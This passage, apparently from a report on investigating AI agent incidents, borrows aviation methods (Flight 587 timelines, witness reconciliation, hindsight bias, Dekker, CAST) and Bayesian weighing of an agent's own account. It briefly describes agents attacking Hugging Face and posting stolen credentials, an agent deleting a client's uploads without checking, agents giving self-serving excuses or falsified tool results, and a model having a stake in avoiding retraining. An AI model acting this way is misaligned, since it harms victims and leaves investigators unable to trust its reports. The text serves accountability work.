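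Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla data, including video and readings from its systems, and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for this data, Tesla said it didn't have it. The plaintiffs obtained a chip from the car and hired a specialist, who recovered evidence of the upload. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. It said its failure to produce the data had been a mistake and denied hiding anything.

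On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury did not have to decide whether Tesla hid the data, so the verdict does not show that it did.

The plaintiffs made progress because they could prove that a particular record had existed. A general request for "all relevant data" had left it to Tesla to say which records existed. People harmed by an AI agent will seldom have a physical chip to examine, but there may be substitutes. An operator's software often stores an identifier for each request it sends to the developer's model, and a list of those identifiers would show which requests the developer's servers had handled. The furniture maker could first ask the accountancy firm for the identifiers and then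 take them to the developer.

The verdict came more than six years after the crash, but the accountancy firm's runtime logs might last a day and the developer's copy of the transcript a month. The client's most urgent step on day eleven is therefore to ask both companies in writing to preserve their records, well before a court has decided who may read them. In US federal courts, a party that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If it destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that destroyed them. The penalties for carelessness are milder, so companies have less reason to stop a routine deletion in time.

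### The case for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Transcripts can contain private messages, customers' files and passwords. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, posted stolen credentials for one another. Publishing such records in full could harm the victims a second time.

NTSB investigators can listen to the full cockpit voice recording after an air crash. US law prohibits the board from releasing the recording publicly, but it can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. The same rule could apply to an AI agent's raw reasoning, provided somebody other than the developer selects the extracts.

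Protecting trade secrets is a more convincing reason to withhold evidence from the public than from investigators. OpenAI removed details of how its research model was trained and how often its computing environments reset. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's October assessment were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. A competitor could learn from such material, but METR had already seen it under a duty of confidence, which shows that a company can give investigators evidence and still protect its secrets.

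Every extra copy of a record creates another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR itself. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The incidents still support keeping the most dangerous records, such as working attack methods and model weights, on the developer's premises and bringing investigators to them. METR worked at OpenAI in roughly this way, and the arrangement would have been less restrictive with more time and a wider scope.

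The strongest argument for secrecy is that companies may be less willing to report without it. A developer that expects every admission to appear in a lawsuit may keep fewer records and invite fewer outsiders in. In aviation, US law partly addresses this problem by barring NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits, although claimants can still obtain the underlying facts by other means. Arnold and Llerena suggest that AI laws could let companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form.

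Mandatory reporting weakens this argument, because a company cannot withhold a report to avoid bad publicity. But a company can report only the incidents it has found. Anthropic discovered its intrusions by searching its own transcripts, and a duty that applies only to known incidents would reward a company that had never looked. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same effect with risk assessments. A law that requires companies to disclose the problems they find also needs to set a minimum standard for how thoroughly they must search.

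Secrecy is hardest to justify when it affects whether records are preserved as well as who can see them. A developer could send an outside body cryptographic hashes of its transcripts and logs on the day it learns of an incident. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about its customers or training methods. If a regulator or court later ordered the developer to hand over the records, the hashes would show whether it had changed them since.

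## How to reconcile accounts that conflict

Even when investigators obtain every record, the records may conflict with one another or with the accounts of the people involved. Air-crash investigators routinely handle such conflicts by securing the evidence, putting everything with a time attached into one timeline, and then comparing the recorder data, wreckage and witness accounts. *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, contains the international rules for these investigations. It has separate parts on protecting evidence and on the independence of investigations.

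### One timeline for Flight 587

On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in the Belle Harbor neighbourhood of New York less than two minutes after take-off. The crash killed all 260 people aboard the Airbus A300 and five on the ground. Many witnesses reported fire in the air, and their reports mattered a great deal because the September 11 attacks had happened two months earlier.

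The tail fin and the rudder, a pedal-controlled panel hinged to the back of the fin, were found in Jamaica Bay, about a mile from the main wreckage. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) combines data from two flight recorders, radar and toll-plaza cameras into one sequence of events.

| Seconds from the loss of the fin | Source | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| −6.5 | Flight data recorder | The right rudder pedal goes down, the first of several full swings |
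| −3.4 | Cockpit voice recorder | The captain asks, "you all right?" |
| 0 | Both recorders | A loud bang and a sideways jolt |
| +7.7 | Toll-plaza cameras | A white streak behind the aircraft |
| +9.1 | Cockpit voice recorder | The first officer says, "we're stuck in it" |
| +14.4 | Cockpit voice recorder | The captain says, "get out of it, get out of it" |

The first officer, who was flying, swung the aircraft from side to side with his pedal movements until the force on the fin reached about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. The fin then broke off. The bang and the jolt are good evidence of when this happened because a microphone recorded the bang and a motion sensor recorded the jolt.

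Even the recorder data needed checking. The airline's formula for converting the recorder's pedal readings was wrong at first. The aircraft's computer had also smoothed the rudder readings before storing them, so the NTSB had to reconstruct the rudder's angle from other data. The pedal readings existed only because American had added sensors to comply with a federal rule, whose deadline fell twelve weeks before the crash.

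The readings still did not show whether the first officer or a fault had moved the pedals. The NTSB tested another A300-600 on the ground, using the autopilot, the yaw damper (a device that makes small rudder corrections automatically), and a pilot's feet on the pedals. Only the pilot's pedal movements produced a recording that matched Flight 587's.

### Witnesses who saw fire

The NTSB's *Witness Group Factual Report* (2002) counts the observations of 354 people.

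| Observation | Share of witnesses | What the physical evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in flight | 56% | No fire damage on the fin or rudder, and no sign of in-flight fire in the engines |
| Definitely no fire | 22% | As above |
| A left bank or turn | 19% | A left bank of 23 degrees shortly before the fin broke off |
| A right bank or turn | 8% | Strong rolling to the right after the first pedal movement |
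| Something falling off | 64% | The fin, the rudder and both engines came off |
| Definitely nothing falling off | 11% | As above |

Those who saw fire disagreed about where it was. Of all witnesses, 23% put it at the fuselage, 9% at the left wing, 6% at the right wing, and 3% at the tail. Trained observers disagreed too. Of two pilots watching from the cockpit of the same waiting JetBlue aircraft, the first officer saw a fireball behind the wing about three seconds before impact, while the captain described flames only after impact.

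Eight days after the crash, the NTSB reported that neither engine showed signs of a fire, but it went on collecting witness statements. It concluded that the witnesses had most likely seen fuel igniting as the engines tore away, or flames from the engines after the tumbling disrupted their airflow. Both would have happened after the fin came off. So the witnesses could be right that they saw fire, although fire did not cause the crash.

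The reports of left and right turns may also describe different moments. The count was unsettled too. In a preliminary summary of 349 accounts in June 2002, the NTSB put each direction at 18%. So part of the apparent disagreement probably came from how investigators classified vague statements.

Accepting the majority's account would have given the wrong answer. One man, working on a raised platform about a mile from the crash site, saw the fin come off first and then both engines. He saw no fire while the aircraft was in the air, only a fireball after it had disappeared behind houses. His account fits the physical evidence better than the majority's, though only 39 of the 354 witnesses reported seeing anything come off the tail.

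### The pilots' own account

The voice recorder, the nearest equivalent to an agent's recorded reasoning, suggests that both pilots thought turbulence from a Boeing 747 ahead of them was throwing the aircraft about. The captain was still urging the first officer to get out of it 14 seconds after the fin broke off.

The crew were wrong about the cause. The NTSB found that the dangerous swings came entirely from the first officer's pedal movements, and that the aircraft would have steadied itself if he had stopped at any time before the fin broke. The voice recording is still the best evidence of what the crew thought they were fighting, but investigators also needed the data recorder to show that they were mistaken.

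The pilots' agreement adds little support to this belief, because they both felt the same motion and the captain could hardly have seen the first officer's feet.

### Safety findings and blame

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. This separation makes accounts easier to reconcile, because investigators can accept that several parties contributed without deciding how much each should pay.

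The NTSB found that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal movements created the forces that broke off the fin. It listed the design of Airbus's rudder system and parts of American's pilot training as contributing factors. An aviation trade press article, AIN's *Airbus, airline react to NTSB findings* (2007), nevertheless begins by saying that the airline and the first officer "are officially being blamed".

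The separation is harder when a company investigates its own agent, because the company's finding about the cause is also its public position on who was at fault, as with Amazon's "user error". In the accountancy case, an investigator could establish that the delete command followed a link without deciding whether the firm owes its client, the furniture maker, anything. Without a separate process for compensation, the furniture maker would gain nothing from the finding.

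### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who investigates the accountancy case already knows that the Drafts folder contained a link to the client's uploads, so deleting the folder without listing its contents looks reckless. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of Fischhoff's 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a short passage about a real event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students weren't told which outcome had occurred. Others were told that one of the four had occurred, though for most of them this was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

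Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across all the events, reading that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its probability by 10.8 percentage points on average and roughly doubled its odds.

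The ending also changed which facts the students thought mattered. They rated the relevance of a sentence saying that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, students who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. An investigator who knows about the lost receipts may likewise pick out a line in the transcript that would have seemed unimportant at the time.

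In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. They overestimated how much they would have known without it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. However, the review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. The bias is probably real, but its size in any one investigation is uncertain.

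According to the review, warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. An AI investigation can go further and put people in the same position as the students who didn't know the outcome. The investigator shows the transcript, cut off just before the delete command, to people who haven't heard about the loss and asks them what could go wrong. If few of them mention links, the danger was less obvious than it looks now.

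### What made sense at the time

In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) offers a method for recovering how the situation looked to the people involved at the time. He assumes that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and available attention. Listing what they should have done doesn't explain why they acted as they did.

Dekker's method has five steps:

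1. Set out the events in plain working language, without psychological labels.
2. Divide a long sequence into episodes.
3. Establish what information was available in each episode and how it changed.
4. Work out the person's goals, knowledge and focus of attention, and so which information they probably noticed.
5. Only then describe the behaviour in general terms, and tie each term to specific evidence.

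Skipping to the last step can produce a neat but empty explanation. Dekker's example is the official report on a 1995 plane crash near Cali, Colombia, which attributes errors to the crew's haste. The remarks that supposedly show haste were spread over more than half an hour of flight, and each had its own context. Once the investigators had settled on haste, they could find signs of it wherever they looked. The same could happen with "carelessness" in the accountancy case. An investigator who accepts the agent's confession can search the transcript for every check it skipped without learning why it skipped any of them.

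The third and fourth steps distinguish the information that was available from what the person noticed. The link to Uploads was available, since one command would have listed it. But nothing in the agent's context mentioned it, and the employee had described the contents as old drafts.

The NTSB's analysis of the first officer shows what this kind of work can add. The first officer had taken American's simulator training four times. In the simulator exercise, pilots took off behind a heavy 747, and their simulated aircraft rolled slightly one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had secretly made the controls ineffective for up to ten seconds. Pilots could come away thinking that turbulence from another aircraft might flip an A300, and that large control movements would have little effect at first.

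The pilot may also have thought he was using only part of the rudder's power, because at Flight 587's speed the pedals reached their limit after about 30% of the travel he had felt when testing them on the ground. Investigators can explain an action without approving of it, and the NTSB still judged his movements unnecessary and excessive.

Dekker's approach needs more caution with an agent. He assumes that people don't come to work to do a bad job, which is reasonable for pilots, but an investigator may be trying to find out whether an agent had a harmful aim. An investigator who reconstructs the agent's point of view may also start to adopt it, as METR's AI analysts tended to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The third step offers some protection, because the investigator checks what the tools returned as well as what the agent wrote about it.

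### Looking beyond the agent

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a method that asks similar questions about everyone and everything that should have kept the system safe. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) explains the model behind it. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a manager, acts on its picture of the current situation and uses feedback to update that picture. Accidents can happen when the picture is wrong, even if no part has broken.

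Her example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a reactor by warming it with a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. The two reacted and produced gas. A safety device then closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the exhaust system. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

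According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a CAST analysis identifies each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that explains them and the flaws in its picture of the situation. An analysis of the accountancy case might begin like this.

| Component | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Context | Flaw in its picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Remove only old drafts | Deleted the folder without listing it | The employee had called the files old drafts | Everything under Drafts was a draft |
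| Employee | Make clear what to delete | Gave a loose instruction | Ask the employee | Perhaps that the agent would check |
| Firm's managers | Limit the agent's permissions | Let it delete client uploads | Ask the managers | Ask the managers |
| Developer | Train the model to check before deleting | Perhaps rewarded finishing quickly | Search the training records | Ask the training staff |

The gaps in the table show whom the investigator still has to question. A transcript can fill most of the first row but little of the last two. The table also makes it harder for the investigator to stop at the agent's confession, because the managers' decision needs explaining whether or not the agent was careless.

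CAST doesn't give investigators a way to decide which account to believe, and neither does the framework of Ezell and colleagues. The most recent count of published applications, *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), found 73 articles that applied one of four systems thinking methods to accidents between 1990 and mid-2018, and only six used CAST or the model behind it. Leveson's enthusiasm is weak evidence that CAST works better than the alternatives, but the method takes little effort to try.

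### What changes when the pilot is a model

The NTSB could test another A300, but it had to rely on colleagues' memories to learn how the first officer usually reacted to turbulence. One captain recalled a 1997 flight on which the first officer had responded to brief turbulence with rapid, full pedal movements in both directions, then insisted that his training called for them. Investigators can replay an AI agent instead of relying on such memories.

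Investigators lose that advantage if the developer locks the model away, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A developer may hold the only copy of a model, whereas an airline can't prevent a test by withdrawing every A300.

A model may also have something like an interest in the finding, because its account can lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it, just as a pilot can lose a licence. Even if the model doesn't care about this, training that rewards favourable descriptions of its own work could bias its account in its own favour.

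### When two accounts count as one

Agreement between two accounts is strong evidence only if each could have been wrong independently of the other. Suppose a transcript contains a falsified tool result. The developer's summary, an AI analyst's report and the agent's later explanation could all repeat it, because all three are based on that transcript. They therefore count as one account of whether the tool ran. A second reader of the transcript can still catch the first reader's mistakes in interpreting it.

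The NTSB's witness group had to reconcile overlapping records. It had written statements from 138 witnesses, interviews with 66, and information about 141 from the FBI and 224 from local police. These figures add up to 569 but cover only 354 people, because several agencies had often spoken to the same person. The group merged the records for each person and counted that person once. It also excluded secondhand accounts, so a driver's statement did not count as an account from a spouse in the same car.

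The group set rules for conflicts within one person's records. The witness's own written statement took priority, then an interview by the group, then the FBI and police summaries, which ranked equally. If two summaries differed on whether the left or right engine was on fire, the group recorded an engine fire without specifying the side. If they differed on whether parts had fallen off, the group recorded neither version. A second member then checked the entries.

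Counting an account twice can make an investigator too confident in a conclusion. Suppose an investigator gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. A report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises that chance to 80%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises it to about 94%, but a second report that merely repeats the first leaves it at 80%.

### A worked example with invented numbers

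The same arithmetic can combine an agent's account with the result of a replay. In a hypothetical case with invented rates, an agent has attacked a real company and says it believed the company was simulated. The investigator wants to know whether that belief caused the attack and starts with a 50% probability that it did.

Suppose the belief drove the attack in 100 of 200 incidents like this one. Suppose also that an agent would claim this 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, because the excuse is easy to produce. That gives 95 true claims and 80 false ones, so the agent's claim raises the probability that the belief drove the attack only from 50% to 54%.

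The investigator then replays the incident with a clear statement that the company is real, and the agent still attacks. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases where the belief drove the original attack, perhaps because the agent didn't trust the statement, and in 80% of cases where the belief didn't drive it. That leaves 19 of the 95 true claims and 64 of the 80 false ones. The chance that the belief drove the attack is now 19 out of 83, or 23%.

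| Change to the example | After the agent's claim | After the replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 23% |
| The investigator starts at 80% | 83% | 54% |
| The investigator starts at 20% | 23% | 7% |
| Agents make the claim falsely only 30% of the time | 76% | 44% |
| The agent attacks as before in 40% of true cases and 60% of false ones | 54% | 44% |
| The agent stops in the replay (80% if true, 20% if false) | 54% | 83% |

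An investigator's initial confidence in the agent strongly affects their conclusion. After the same replay, an investigator who was fairly confident in the agent ends up close to undecided, while a neutral colleague ends up sceptical. The two should report that their initial views differed, because the replay alone won't make them agree.

Double counting can distort the estimates in this example too. If the agent's claim appears in its recorded reasoning, its later explanation and the developer's summary, an investigator who treats these as three independent accounts would reach 63% before the replay instead of 54%. Counting a second set of replays in the same flawed simulator as new evidence would cause a similar error in the other direction, lowering the final figure from 23% to 7%.

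But investigators rarely know these rates. To estimate how often agents make this excuse falsely, they would need many incidents in which they had established the truth by other means. Researchers can plant a known motive in a test model and check the model's account against it, but a planted motive may not behave like one that arose in ordinary training. The question may also not have a yes-or-no answer, since a belief can be one of several influences. "Clear" is also a matter of degree. Hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, while one blunt line stopped its original plan.

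These are good reasons not to publish "23%" as a finding, but the calculation still helps check which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Starting from 50%, with the agent's claim as in the example, the final figure falls below 50% whenever the replay result is more than about 1.2 times as likely if the belief did not drive the attack as if it did. An investigator can defend the claim that the ratio is above 1.2 much more easily than an exact rate. If plausible inputs give figures on both sides of 50%, the finding should be that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

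The NTSB could show that the first officer's initial movement on Flight 587 pushed the rudder as far as it would go, but not whether he had meant to push it that far. It described both possibilities as equally likely and made its recommendations without choosing between them.
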